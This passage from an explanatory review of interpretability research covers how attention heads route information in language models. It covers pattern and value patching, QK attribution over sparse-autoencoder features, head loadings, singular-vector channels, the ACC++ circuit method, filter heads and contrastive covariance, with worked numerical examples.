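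| Attention patterns | Values | Logit difference | Share of the gap restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red prompt | Red prompt | 4 | 100% |
| Blue prompt | Blue prompt | −2 | 0% |
| Red prompt | Blue prompt | 3 | 5/6, or 83% |
| Blue prompt | Red prompt | −1 | 1/6, or 17% |

The first two rows are ordinary runs. With the patterns alone, the model goes back to preferring "key", so the difference between the prompts in these layers is mostly one of routing. This is expected because the sentence about the contents of the boxes is identical in both prompts. The result could be the opposite for a pair in which Maria opens the red box both times but the key and the coin swap places. The heads could then attend to the same position in both prompts, but the object there would be different, so the values should account for most of the gap.

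*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) reports a similar test on looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times. In one example, the first prompt contains the rule that C leads to D, and the model answers D. The second contains the rules that A leads to B and C leads to E, and the model answers B. Moving only the attention pattern from the first prompt to the second should make the head attend to the rule about C but read the second prompt's version of it, giving E. Moving the head's whole output should give D. The two patches did select these different answers. Neither original run produces E, so a general disturbance from patching is unlikely to explain that result.

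Experiments can also show that an effect depends mainly on content. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studied how a model recognises a word that the tokenizer has split into pieces. Information from the first piece reaches the later one through a few heads in an early layer. Patching the values accounted for almost all of the effect, while patching the queries, keys or attention patterns changed almost nothing.

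The result can depend on which heads the experimenter patches, so the choice needs a control. To choose heads to patch in models that process images and text, *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) tested all 1,152 heads one at a time on a set of discovery examples and used a rule fixed in advance to decide how many to keep. As a control, it used random heads from the same layers as the chosen ones.

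### When the two shares mislead

In the example with the boxes, the two shares add up to 100%, but nothing guarantees this. The full difference between the outputs of a head on two prompts is

A₁V₁ − A₂V₂ = (A₁ − A₂)V₂ + A₂(V₁ − V₂) + (A₁ − A₂)(V₁ − V₂).

The first term is the effect of changing the pattern alone and the second is the effect of changing the values alone. The third appears only when both change. It can be as large as the whole difference, as in these two simplified cases, where a head puts all its weight on one of two positions:

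| Case | Weights, prompt 1 | Values, prompt 1 | Weights, prompt 2 | Values, prompt 2 | Output on prompts 1 and 2 | Patterns alone | Values alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both changes needed | (1, 0) | (10, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 10 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either change enough | (1, 0) | (10, 10) | (0, 1) | (10, 0) | 10 and 0 | 10 | 10 |

Patching either half alone restores nothing in the first case and everything in the second. Experimenters should therefore report how much each half restores alone and how much both restore together. Heads can interact in the same way. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, patching one head closed 17% of the gap and patching two others together closed 7%, but patching all three closed 39%.

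The prompts also have to line up token by token. An attention pattern is a table of weights between numbered positions, so if the second prompt has one extra word near the start, the transplanted weights will apply to the wrong tokens. Haklay and colleagues relax this requirement for circuit discovery by labelling stretches of text by their role, so that "war" and "Black Plague", for example, can both count as the subject of a sentence. Researchers can then combine measurements from prompts of different lengths, but the labelling doesn't determine how to divide a weight meant for "war" between the two words of "Black Plague". Rewriting one prompt to match the other avoids the problem, although the result may be less natural than the text the researchers wanted to study.

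The hardest limitation to avoid is that routing in early layers affects content in later layers, and vice versa. In the example with the boxes, the final position can attend to the right object only after an earlier head has brought it the word "red" or "blue". That earlier head may have the same attention pattern on both prompts and differ only in its values. If the experimenter patches the first half of the model and lets the second half respond, the values may restore most of the gap, and the same behavior will look like a matter of content. The deciding input alternates in this way in the IOI circuit, where it is a key for the induction heads, a value for the S-inhibition heads and a query for the name movers.

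The experimenter can control how far a change spreads through the model. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* recorded a state from the unpatched run and restored it in the patched run, which stops the patch from acting through that state. If a change in early values loses its effect when later attention patterns are held at their original settings, the content mattered because it changed the routing. The share of an effect attributed to routing or content therefore depends on which layers are tested and how the rest of the model is allowed to respond.

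## How can an attention score be broken into pairs of features?

Patching a head's query or key can show that it matters where the head attends. However, the head computes its query from the whole residual stream, which may represent dozens of things, and patching the query replaces them all at once. Kamath and colleagues developed a more precise method, QK attribution, which divides a single attention score among pairs of features, one at the query position and one at the key position.

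### Multiplying out the score

The method works because the score x_qᵀ W_QK x_k is bilinear. Suppose a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has learned a dictionary of features for the residual stream that the head reads. The vectors at the query and key positions are then

x_q = Σ_i a_i v_i + b + e_q

x_k = Σ_j c_j v_j + b + e_k.

Here the v's are the feature directions, and a_i and c_j are how active each feature is at the query and key positions. The bias b is a constant vector that the SAE adds for every input, and e_q and e_k are the errors, meaning whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Substituting both lines into the score and multiplying out gives

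score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i c_j (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j) + terms that involve a bias or an error.

Each term in the double sum is the contribution of one pair of features. The number in brackets depends only on the model's weights and the dictionary, and measures how strongly this head matches feature i with feature j. The activations measure how much of each feature is present in this prompt. A negative contribution makes the head less likely to attend to that position.

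All the terms, including those with biases and errors, add up exactly to the score. Researchers sort the terms by size and read the descriptions of the features in the largest ones. If 50 features are active at each position, there are 2,500 pairs to sort.

The term that pairs the query-side bias with a key feature raises the score of key positions that contain that feature, whatever the query position contains. The term that pairs a query feature with the key-side bias usually matters little, because in the simplest kind of attention layer it adds the same amount to the score at every key position, and softmax cancels anything that all positions share.

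Layer normalisation and rotary position embeddings complicate both this formula and the basic equation for the score. Kamath and colleagues first apply a linear approximation of the normalisation step to the feature vectors, and say the method can be extended to rotary embeddings.

A year before the method was named, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, wrote the attention score as a double sum over SAE features and applied it to GPT-2 small. They examined an induction head on a text that contains "WebM" twice. The head attended from the second "Web" to the first "M", and the largest contributions to the score paired a query feature for "Web" with a key feature for "the previous token was 'Web'". Earlier work on induction heads had predicted this match, so the example is a useful check on the method.

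Ge and colleagues also returned to the indirect object task, in which GPT-2 small has to choose "Mary" over the repeated name "John". They compared a prompt that begins "When John and Mary went to the store" with one that begins "When Mary and John". The same heads were involved in both cases, but the features differed. When "Mary" came second, the key-side feature that mattered marked a name that follows "and". When "Mary" came first, the model relied on a feature for the person the text is mainly about. Ge and colleagues describe this account as simplified, but it suggests that the same circuit of heads can attend to the right name for two different reasons.

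### A worked example

Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a version of the Aunt Sally prompt in which the aunt's name is Mary Sue. The prompt stops after the second "Aunt Mary", and the model continues with "Sue". Two kinds of feature pairs helped the relevant heads attend to "Sue". Query features for "Mary" matched key features for "token after 'Mary'", and query features for the name of an aunt or uncle matched key features for the same concept.

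Suppose these pairs contribute 3 and 1 to the score, and that nothing else contributes (the numbers are invented):

| Query feature | Key feature: "token after 'Mary'" | Key feature: "name of an aunt or uncle" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3 | 0 |
| "name of an aunt or uncle" | 0 | 1 |

The score is 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 4. Without the "Mary" pair, it would be 1. If the only other position has a score of 2, removing that pair lowers the attention weight on "Sue" from 0.88 to 0.27.

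In practice, experimenters remove a feature rather than a pair, which deletes a whole row or column of the table. In this example, removing a feature has the same effect as removing its pair because the cross terms are zero. But if the key feature "token after 'Mary'" also contributed 0.5 together with the aunt-or-uncle query feature, the score would be 4.5. Removing the key feature would then lower the score by 3.5, although the "Mary" pair accounts for only 3 of that.

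The zeros show that two separate feature matches make the head attend to "Sue". If there were only one, such as a match between a query for the name and a key for the name, each entry in the table would be a number for the query feature times a number for the key feature. The product of the two cross terms would then have to equal 3 × 1, so neither could be zero. Kamath and colleagues found no strong cross terms in the real example either, so the head used at least two independent matches. They also found several weaker matches, including a general tendency to attend to names that came from the query-side bias.

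### Which heads carried the information?

A model has many heads, and most of their scores have no bearing on a given answer. To choose which scores to explain, Kamath and colleagues combine QK attribution with attribution graphs. For each edge in a graph they compute head loadings, which measure how much of the edge each head carried. For an edge from a source feature s at position p_s to a target feature t at position p_t in the next layer, the loading of head h is

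loading_h = a_s a_t (v_tᵀ W_OV v_s) · A_h(p_t, p_s).

The a's are the two features' activations, and the v's are their directions. The bracket measures how strongly this head's OV circuit maps the source feature to the target feature, and A_h(p_t, p_s) is the head's attention weight from the target's position to the source's. The sum over all heads in the layer is attention's contribution to the edge, and the MLP and the residual stream contribute the rest.

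For example, suppose the activations are 2 and 3. One head has an attention weight of 0.9, but its OV circuit barely connects the two features, so the bracket is 0.05. Another head has a weight of only 0.3 but a bracket of 1. Multiplying the activations, weight and bracket gives loadings of 0.27 for the first head and 1.8 for the second. The second head therefore accounts for 87% of what the two transfer together, even though the first has the larger attention weight and would stand out more in a plot of those weights.

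This formula works only if information passes through at most one attention layer between the two features, so Kamath and colleagues train an SAE on the residual stream at every layer. They also tried SAEs on the outputs of attention layers and multi-token transcoders, which replace an attention layer with sparse features. With both alternatives, reconstruction errors built up across layers until they dominated the attributions.

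Using SAEs in this way leaves the original, nonlinear MLPs in place, so the researchers have to estimate influence through the MLPs from gradients. Suppose a neuron outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. One feature contributes 4 to the input and the others contribute −3, for a total of 1. The gradient-based estimate of the feature's influence is 4, but removing the feature would lower the neuron's output only from 1 to 0. Kamath and colleagues warn that such attributions may be uninterpretable or may hold only for the prompt being studied.

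With both tools, a researcher can pick an edge that crosses positions, use the loadings to find the heads responsible, and then list the feature pairs behind those heads' scores. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced a public version of the tools for Qwen3-1.7B, an open model not made by Anthropic. This version uses a sparse replacement for the attention layers and lists both the top feature pairs and the features that contribute most overall.

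### Aunt Sally

The earlier attribution graph for the Aunt Sally prompt showed only that the name came from the first sentence. The head loadings identified a small set of heads that carried the name. According to the QK attributions, these heads combine two searches, one for any name and one for the name of an aunt or uncle.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues chose the heads with high loadings, roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. They scaled down the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only where these heads compute their attention scores. The heads could still copy "Sally" if they attended to it, so the experiment changed only the routing. The model then suggested generic names for an aunt instead of repeating "Sally".

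Kamath and colleagues suspect that the experiment needed so many heads because when one head stops attending to "Sally", heads in later layers make up for it. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they got the same effect with fewer than half as many heads.

They also traced how "Sally" came to have an aunt feature. Another group of heads attends from "Sally" to the first "Aunt" and writes that the previous token was "Aunt". In these heads, query features for first names matched key features for titles that precede a name, such as "Aunt" or "Mr." These are the previous-token heads of the induction circuit, but on this prompt they seem to attend to a title, not just to whichever token is one place back. Kamath and colleagues did not study the role of position, which must matter when a text contains several names with titles.

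The result partly shows which rule the model follows. The heads depend on more than whether a word is a name, since removing a single, more specific feature was enough to stop them. But a feature for the names of aunts and uncles would presumably also be active on "Bob" in "Uncle Bob", so it is unclear how the model would choose if the text mentioned both an aunt and an uncle.

### The French antonym

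When a French prompt asks for the opposite of "petit" ("small"), Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "grand". The researchers had guessed from the earlier graph that some heads turn features for "small" into features for "large".

The head loadings support this guess, since a limited group of heads carried the edges from "small" to "large". The QK attributions suggest that "opposite" features at the query position and "adjective" features at the key position activate these heads, since both raised their attention scores. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features on the query side, the model became much less likely to answer "grand" and began to predict "petit" and words with similar meanings, such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing the "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

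The model's wrong answers were still French words about smallness, so the intervention seems to have made it lose the instruction to reverse the meaning, rather than simply confusing it.

### The multiple-choice question

For the question about the end of World War II, QK attributions supplied the step that the earlier graph had left out, which is why the model chose option B. The heads that carried "B" matched "correct answer" features on the key side with two things on the query side. One was the bias, which means that these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. The other was a feature that Luger and colleagues describe as being about to answer a multiple-choice question, which strengthens the tendency when it is useful. (They later found that, on ordinary text, the same head also picks out other kinds of relevant content.)

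To test the explanation, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "correct answer" features on the key side at option B, first without any other change and then while adding them to option A or C. The model's choice changed with the features, as expected if the explanation is correct. These features can explain why the heads attended to B rather than A or C because they distinguish B from the other options, unlike the options' format or distance from the end of the prompt.

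The graph suggests that the model recognised 1945 as correct by combining features for "1945" as the end of World War II with features for "end of World War II" in the question. The team could not trace this step further because most of the input from other positions was in the error nodes.

### When the answer depends on which head attends

In these three cases, a head attends to the right position and moves useful content from it. Kamath and colleagues found a different mechanism when they prompted the model to check a statement. Claude 3.5 Haiku outputs "Yes" when given "Answer with yes or no. The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow".

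The team expected the model to recall the color of a banana and compare it with the color in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. They traced "Yes" back to a feature for plausible properties of things, and "No" back to a feature for discordant statements. Both features received strong input from the word "banana", and in both cases this input came from much the same general noun features and some banana features. The small differences did not explain why one prompt led to "plausible" and the other to "discordant".

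However, different heads had carried the information. Kamath and colleagues call them concordance heads and discordance heads. Both kinds attend from the color to "banana", but under opposite conditions:

| | "yellow" | "red" |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the color–banana pair on the concordance heads' score | Raises it | Lowers it |
| Effect of the color–banana pair on the discordance heads' score | Lowers it | Raises it |
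| Heads that carry information from "banana" | Concordance | Discordance |
| What they write at the color | "Plausible property" | "Discordant statement" |
| Answer | Yes | No |

The answer therefore depends on which heads attended to "banana", not on which features they read from it. Each kind of head has its own OV circuit, so one kind turns the same input into approval and the other turns it into rejection. An attribution graph without head loadings would show an edge from "banana" to the verdict in both cases, but not why the verdicts differ.

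The team tested this on the yellow prompt by strengthening one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature in these heads' queries. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either kind could also reverse an answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" with a concordance head took a larger change than turning "Yes" into "No" with a discordance head. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, so that finding one aspect wrong affects the answer more than finding one correct. Similarly, a person can reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 from the size of the number alone.

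The same heads seem to check arithmetic. The model answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" to "18+6=23?". At "23", features for numbers separated by intervals of 5 were active on the query side. These features raised the concordance heads' score and lowered the discordance heads' score when paired with a feature for "5" at the second number, and did the reverse when paired with a feature for "6". Again the team found no clear sign that the model first works out the sum and then compares it with 23. The evidence is weaker than for the banana example because the team reports attention patterns and attributions but no intervention on this prompt.

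The eigenvalues of W_QK, which do not depend on the choice of features, were mostly positive for the concordance heads and mostly negative for the discordance heads. Roughly, positive eigenvalues mean that a head gives high scores when the query and key resemble each other, and negative eigenvalues mean that it does so when they do not match.

Research on other models suggests the same. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studied four open models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The models judged short solutions that either got a sum wrong, such as "5 + 8 = 16", or did the sum correctly but then stated a different number as the final answer. A fast approximation to patching showed that fewer than 0.1% of the connections between components were enough to reproduce the models' judgements. These circuits relied on "consistency heads", which check whether the numbers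 in a solution match on the surface. Patching a few of these heads was enough to control the verdict.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also found that the models check for errors in the middle layers but mostly compute the sum in later ones, so the check happens before the correct result is fully available. When they copied activations from later layers back into earlier ones, the models became much better at detecting errors. If larger models work similarly, a "Yes" may mean only that a statement passed some quick tests, even when the model could have computed the answer.

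### From single prompts to general rules

A QK attribution explains one score on one prompt. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried to derive rules that apply to any text. They trained a separate SAE on the output of each head in GPT-2 small and looked for the combinations of input features that activate each output feature.

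For a given output feature, they score the input features in two ways. The value score measures how strongly a feature at the key position would activate the output feature if the head attended to it. The attention score for a pair measures how strongly a query feature makes the head attend to a key feature. Both scores come directly from the weights. Three kinds of rule follow:

- **Skip-gram rules:** a key feature followed later in the text by a query feature activates the output feature. One feature in the first layer is active when "If" comes before "then".
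- **Absence rules:** a third feature attracts the head's attention but does not activate the output, so the rule applies only when that feature is missing.
- **Counting rules:** the result depends on how often something appears. One feature is more active when the word "games" occurs several times.

The input dictionary has 24,576 features, so there are about 604 million possible pairs. To narrow these down, Friedman and colleagues took the 100 key features with the highest value scores and, for each, the 100 query features with the highest attention scores. They then ranked these 10,000 pairs, either by multiplying the two scores or by using gradients to estimate how much each pair matters on a small sample of text.

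The skip-gram rules were tested on 100 output features per head by using them to predict whether each feature would be active on a piece of text. About 100 rules were enough to describe most features well. The gradient method found more of the active cases with fewer rules, but also made more false predictions. Features in later layers needed more rules, and the predictions were still worse. Even where the method works, 100 rules is a long explanation for one feature of one head.

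Absence rules were common. One feature is active at the end of web addresses, when "://" comes before "com". If the address contains "twitter", the head attends to "twitter" instead of "://", because "twitter" has a higher attention score with "com" (0.097 against 0.079). The value score of "twitter" is slightly negative, which suppresses the feature. Someone looking only at examples that activate the feature could easily miss this exception. Distracting features of this kind appeared in 5% to 25% of the texts that matched a skip-gram rule. In the first layer, adding a distracting word to the start of a text lowered the feature's activation, and adding more copies lowered it further.

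The test may make the rules look more accurate than they are. The positive examples were those that activated a feature most strongly, and the negative examples were random texts in which it was inactive. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that random texts rarely include near misses, such as a Twitter address, which are most likely to expose an overly simple rule.

They also list several assumptions behind the method. Each rule uses only one feature per position, although a score is the sum of many pairs. "If" and "then" might match strongly, while features for their positions lower the score when the tokens are far apart. The method also looks for key features that both attract attention and activate the output, but different features can play these two roles. A head might attend to the previous token because of its position, while its output depends on that token being an adjective. They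 also took the input dictionary from earlier work, and it may not be the best one for describing attention.

### What errors and dictionaries do to an explanation

Every explanation of this kind depends on an SAE, and an SAE leaves some of the residual stream unexplained. In a QK attribution the errors on the two sides multiply with everything else. Writing f for the part that features and bias explain, the score is

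f_qᵀ W_QK f_k + f_qᵀ W_QK e_k + e_qᵀ W_QK f_k + e_qᵀ W_QK e_k.

Three of the four terms contain an error, and an error can affect a head's scores more than its size suggests. An SAE learns to reconstruct the whole vector, but a head in GPT-2 small compares queries and keys of only 64 dimensions, which it computes from a 768-dimensional residual stream. An error that is small overall may lie mostly in the directions the head uses.

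Errors matter most when two positions have similar scores. Suppose a head gives option B a score of 4.0 and option A a score of 3.6. Features account for 3.0 of B's score and 3.2 of A's, and errors account for the rest. A list of the top pairs at B might look convincing, but on the features alone, A would have the higher score. Researchers should therefore report the error terms at the competing positions as well as at the chosen one.

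Kamath and colleagues list the errors with the other terms, so a reader can see how much is missing. Ge and colleagues remove them from their graphs because nobody can interpret them, and Friedman and colleagues leave them out of their formulas. Researchers can partly guard against these omissions by changing a feature in the real model, where the errors are still present. If the model then stops outputting "Sally", the feature mattered, whatever else contributed to the score.

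The choice of dictionary affects the explanation even when the errors are small. Suppose one dictionary has a single feature for the names of relatives, and its pair contributes 3 to a score. A larger dictionary might replace it with two overlapping features whose pairs contribute 1.5 each. The total is the same, but a different pair that contributes 2 would now rank first. The ranking of pairs therefore depends partly on how finely the dictionary divides concepts.

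A small dictionary can also make pairs hard to interpret. *Attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams*, an online post, used a dictionary of about 16,000 features to rank pairs for heads in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. The strongest pair for one head connected references to the Hall of Fame with "numerical patterns or symbols related to lists". The post attributes this to poor feature descriptions and features that mix several concepts. It also used only the weights and ignored rotary position embeddings, so its tables may pair features that never occur together in real text.

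The features that matter most for attention may also be hard to describe in terms of words. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) used the weights of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models to find features that should strongly affect the next layer's attention. Removing them confirmed this. On the query side, removing one typically changed attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a comparable feature, depending on the model and layer. On the key side, the ratio was 9 to 37.

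Liu and Deng then separated features that correspond to a clear group of words, such as "cold" and "frozen", from those that do not. In most layers of the Gemma models, the features without such a group tended to have more influence on attention. The early layers of Llama 3.1 were an exception. A researcher who keeps only the features with obvious word meanings may therefore discard many of those that determine where a head attends. Some of the discarded features could be easy to understand from examples. A feature for "token after 'Mary'", for instance, could fail Liu and Deng's test because almost any word can follow "Mary".

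One remedy is to choose a dictionary that makes attention simpler to describe. Kamath and colleagues point to earlier work that trained SAEs with a penalty on the number of interacting pairs, so that fewer pairs would account for each score. Friedman and colleagues propose learning the input and output features together and favouring those that lead to shorter rules.

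## Can query-key space be decomposed without a feature dictionary?

QK attributions depend on a feature dictionary trained for another purpose, usually to reconstruct the whole residual stream. A head's query and key weights already determine which parts of the residual stream can affect its attention scores, so some researchers look for meaningful directions in those weights. Others compare queries and keys on examples that differ in a known way.

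### Reading directions off the weight matrix

Singular value decomposition (SVD) is a standard way to write any matrix as a sum of simple pieces. For a head's QK matrix it gives

W_QK = Σ_m σ_m u_m v_mᵀ.

The u's are perpendicular unit vectors on the query side, the v's are perpendicular unit vectors on the key side, and each σ is a number that gives the strength of the pair. Substituting this into the attention score gives

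score = Σ_m σ_m (x_q · u_m)(v_m · x_k).

Each term acts as a channel. It is large and positive when the query position has a lot of u_m and the key position has a lot of v_m. In GPT-2 small there are at most 64 terms, one for each dimension of the queries and keys, whereas a QK attribution can involve thousands of feature pairs. The decomposition also has no cross terms or reconstruction errors.

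However, even a random matrix has an SVD, so the directions need not correspond to anything the model uses. *Beyond Components* (2025) provides some evidence that they do, from head 6 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, a name mover in the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Separate directions in this head seemed to have different functions, such as separating meanings, picking out important entities and marking the start of a sequence.

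### Why singular vectors might match features

In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) studied the question in a small artificial model whose features they could observe. The model learned to store 20 features in 10-dimensional vectors while an attention head learned to attend whenever one particular feature was present in the query token and another in the key token. After training, W_QK had a single large singular value, and the two corresponding singular vectors pointed along those two features. In a larger version with 100 features, the head had to match 20 pairs of features with different strengths, and each pair got its own channel.

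W_QK has to map the key feature close to the query feature to give the right pair a high score, and away from everything else to keep other scores low. Together, these requirements push the two features towards being a pair of singular vectors. Singular vectors are always perpendicular to each other, so several pairs can align with them at once only if the pairs' features are nearly perpendicular too. In the toy model, the features became perpendicular during training, probably because overlapping features are harder to reconstruct.

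The paper also proves a simple case, in which only one pair of features, x₁ and y₁, matters to the head and all features are spread evenly in all directions. The best possible W_QK is then a multiple of x₁y₁ᵀ, so the alignment is exact. If the features are spread slightly unevenly, the alignment is approximate.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the researchers tested indirectly whether channels match features. If they do, and only a few features matter on a given prompt, then a few channels should explain why a head prefers one position to the others. For the IOI heads of Pythia-160M, a small open model, one to four channels were typically enough. Randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the channels' strengths removed this sparsity, so differences in strength alone don't explain it.

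The count of one to four channels can make a head look simpler than it is, because it is the smallest number of channels whose contributions sum to at least the total. If four channels contribute 5, 4, −4 and −3, the total is 2, so the first channel is enough to reach it alone, although all four are large. A second measure, which ignores the signs, also showed contributions becoming more concentrated during training. Neither measure identifies what the channels represent, and some could point along a direction that many features share.

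### Tracing signals with ACC++

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, use these channels to trace why a head attended where it did and which earlier parts of the model caused it. Their method, ACC++, improves on an earlier one called attention-causal communication (ACC). It has four steps:

1. Choose a head and a pair of positions with a high attention weight between them.
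2. Split the residual stream at the query position into the outputs of all earlier components: the token embedding, the attention heads and the MLPs.
3. Project each output onto each of the head's query-side singular vectors. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. For a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, there are about 7,500.
4. Estimate how much each candidate raises the attention weight, then remove candidates from the top of the list until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the explanation.

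The same procedure works on the key side, where the researchers remove a signal from every key position at once.

The fourth step uses the full softmax, so it takes the competing positions into account. The estimate comes from a method called Integrated Gradients, which adds up a candidate's effect on the weight as all the scores grow from zero to their actual values. At each point along the way, the effect is proportional to

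p_s (C_s − Σ_j p_j C_j).

Here p_j is the attention weight on position j at that point, C_j is the amount the candidate adds to position j's score, and s is the chosen position. A candidate that adds the same amount to every position's score therefore gets a value of zero.

For example, suppose a head can read from ten positions and there are three candidates (ignoring the square root in the softmax):

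| Candidate | Added to the chosen position's score | Added to each of the other nine scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 |

The attention weight on the chosen position is 0.86. A contributes most to its score, but removing A leaves the weight at 0.86. Removing B lowers it to 0.23. Franco and colleagues set the threshold in their main IOI experiments at 2.5 divided by the number of available positions, which is 0.25 here, so the procedure would stop after removing B. The earlier method, ACC, approximated the softmax linearly, which brought irrelevant components into the explanation.

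ACC++ computes the estimates only once and doesn't search every combination, so it may not find the smallest set. The threshold is also a rule of thumb, and a lower one gives a larger graph.

A circuit for a whole prompt is built by starting from the components that directly affect the answer, applying the procedure to each head among them, and repeating it for the heads that sent the signals. This takes one run of the model, with no patching and no second prompt for comparison. The rotation from rotary position embeddings is applied to the residual stream vectors instead of the matrix, so each head needs only one SVD for all positions.

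### How readable are the graphs?

ACC++ produces much smaller graphs than ACC. The table gives the average number of edges per IOI prompt and two measures of how well a language model could describe the signals.

| Model | Edges with ACC | Edges with ACC++ | Signals that pass the interpretability test | Median accuracy of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 639 | 154 | 63% | 0.70 |
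| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 50% | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 31% | 0.60 |

A smaller graph is easier to read but could leave out something important. ACC++ scored about as well as ACC when compared against circuits from earlier studies. Removing the signals ACC++ found changed the models' performance on IOI more than removing random signals did, while barely altering the residual stream. Most of the signals used a single singular direction.

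For the interpretability test, Franco and colleagues searched a collection of text for the token pairs that most strongly activated each signal. One language model wrote a short description of the top 40 examples. Another received 20 of these mixed with 20 random examples and judged which fit the description. A signal passed if the judge accepted the top examples significantly more often than the random ones.

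This is a lenient standard, because guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5 and random examples are easy to reject, as in Friedman and colleagues' test of attention rules. Even so, more than two-thirds of the signals in Gemma, the largest of the three models, failed. The median accuracy in Gemma was only 0.60, compared with 0.76 for SAE features in earlier work. Three models are too few to show that the method gets worse with size, but the results give no reason to expect most signals in a much larger model to be readable.

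One of the Gemma graphs traces how the model completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". An MLP in layer 17 adds a signal at "is" that directs a head in the next layer toward geographic associations. The head attends to "Dallas" and carries "Austin" to the final position. The signal explains why the head attends to "Dallas", which a graph with frozen attention patterns would not. But ACC++ does not trace what caused an MLP to write a signal, so the explanation stops at layer 17. Some of the other labels, such as "predictable continuations", are too vague to explain much.

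*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to ten models with up to 32 billion parameters. It also decomposed the OV matrix. Under this decomposition, a head passes information only when the two tokens match on a QK channel and the token being read activates an OV direction. Words with specific meanings, such as "Newton", tended to activate the OV directions more strongly than words like "he". This fits the paper's finding that vague words absorb more from their context.

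### One task, many circuits

Because ACC++ produces a separate graph for each prompt, Franco and colleagues could check whether a model always does the same task in the same way. They wrote 3,000 IOI prompts using 15 wordings. The correct name came first in the opening clause in half of the prompts and second in the rest. They grouped the graphs by how many signals the graphs shared.

In GPT-2 Small, the graphs split cleanly into two groups according to the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, they grouped mainly by wording, and in Gemma-2 2B neither division was clear.

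The GPT-2 graphs suggest why the order of the names matters. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the right answer is the second name, "Kelly". Four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that is automatically described as marking the second item in a parallel pair, and another head writes a matching signal at the final "to". A name mover then attends from "to" to "Kelly" because the signals match. When the right name comes first, the same name mover receives different signals, which seem to represent more general cues about parallel structure.

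The SAE features that Ge and colleagues found also varied with the order of the names. This agreement is encouraging because the two methods derive their directions from different sources.

Franco and colleagues also translated IOI prompts into Spanish, French and Portuguese and gave them to mGPT, a multilingual model. The model used mostly the same heads and MLPs in all four languages, but many of the signals differed. The graphs grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. Languages with more similar grammar had more similar graphs, though the correlation of 0.83 comes from only six pairs of languages.

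### Filter heads

With ACC++, researchers find a direction first and then have to interpret it. The alternative is to choose a property and look for the directions that represent it, which is easiest in heads whose function is already fairly clear.

*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers et al., 2025) found "filter heads" in Llama-70B. When a prompt lists some items and then asks for the fruit, these heads attend from the end of the prompt to the fruit. When the researchers copied the heads' queries from that prompt into one that had a different list and asked for a vehicle, the heads attended to the fruit in the new list. The queries therefore contain something like the test "is this a fruit?", which doesn't depend on the particular list.

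Changing one head often didn't affect the answer because other heads compensated, so the researchers trained a mask to select a small set. When they patched these heads, the model chose the item that fitted the copied test 86% of the time. They had selected the heads using categories of objects, but the figure was nearly as high for people's professions (84%). It was about 50% for nationalities and only 4% for rhymes, which suggests the heads filter by meaning rather than sound.

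Copied queries also worked across languages and list formats, but not when the question came before the list. In that case, the model seems to check each item as it reads it and store the result at that item's position. The order of the prompt can therefore determine whether the model answers the same question using the criterion encoded in the query or the results already stored at the items' positions.

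### Contrastive covariance

Copying a whole query moves everything in it. To find the part that represents one property, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, compare query-key products when the property matches and when it does not:

ΔC = E[q kᵀ | match] − E[q kᵀ | no match].

Here q and k are the head's query and key vectors, and E is the average over many examples. The product q kᵀ is the matrix of every query entry multiplied by every key entry. If the two conditions differ only in the chosen property, subtracting one average from the other cancels the contribution of everything else.

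Suppose queries and keys have two entries, one for color (1 for red, −1 for blue) and one for shape (1 for round, −1 for square). When the colors match, the product of the color entries is always 1. When they differ, it is always −1. If shapes are random in both conditions, every other product averages to zero, and so

ΔC = [2, 0; 0, 0],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Only the color entries remain.

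In a real head the property may lie along any direction, so Lee and colleagues apply SVD to ΔC to find the directions that represent the property in queries and the corresponding directions in keys. They estimate the property's rank, or how many dimensions it occupies, as the number of directions needed to account for 99% of the sum of ΔC's squared entries.

They first tested the method on a task where they knew the right answer. A single attention head received 16 items, each containing two hidden codes and a label. It also received a selector with the same two codes as one of the items, and had to output that item's label. The researchers chose how many dimensions each code had. As long as the two codes together had fewer dimensions than the head, the method recovered the number of dimensions in each code.

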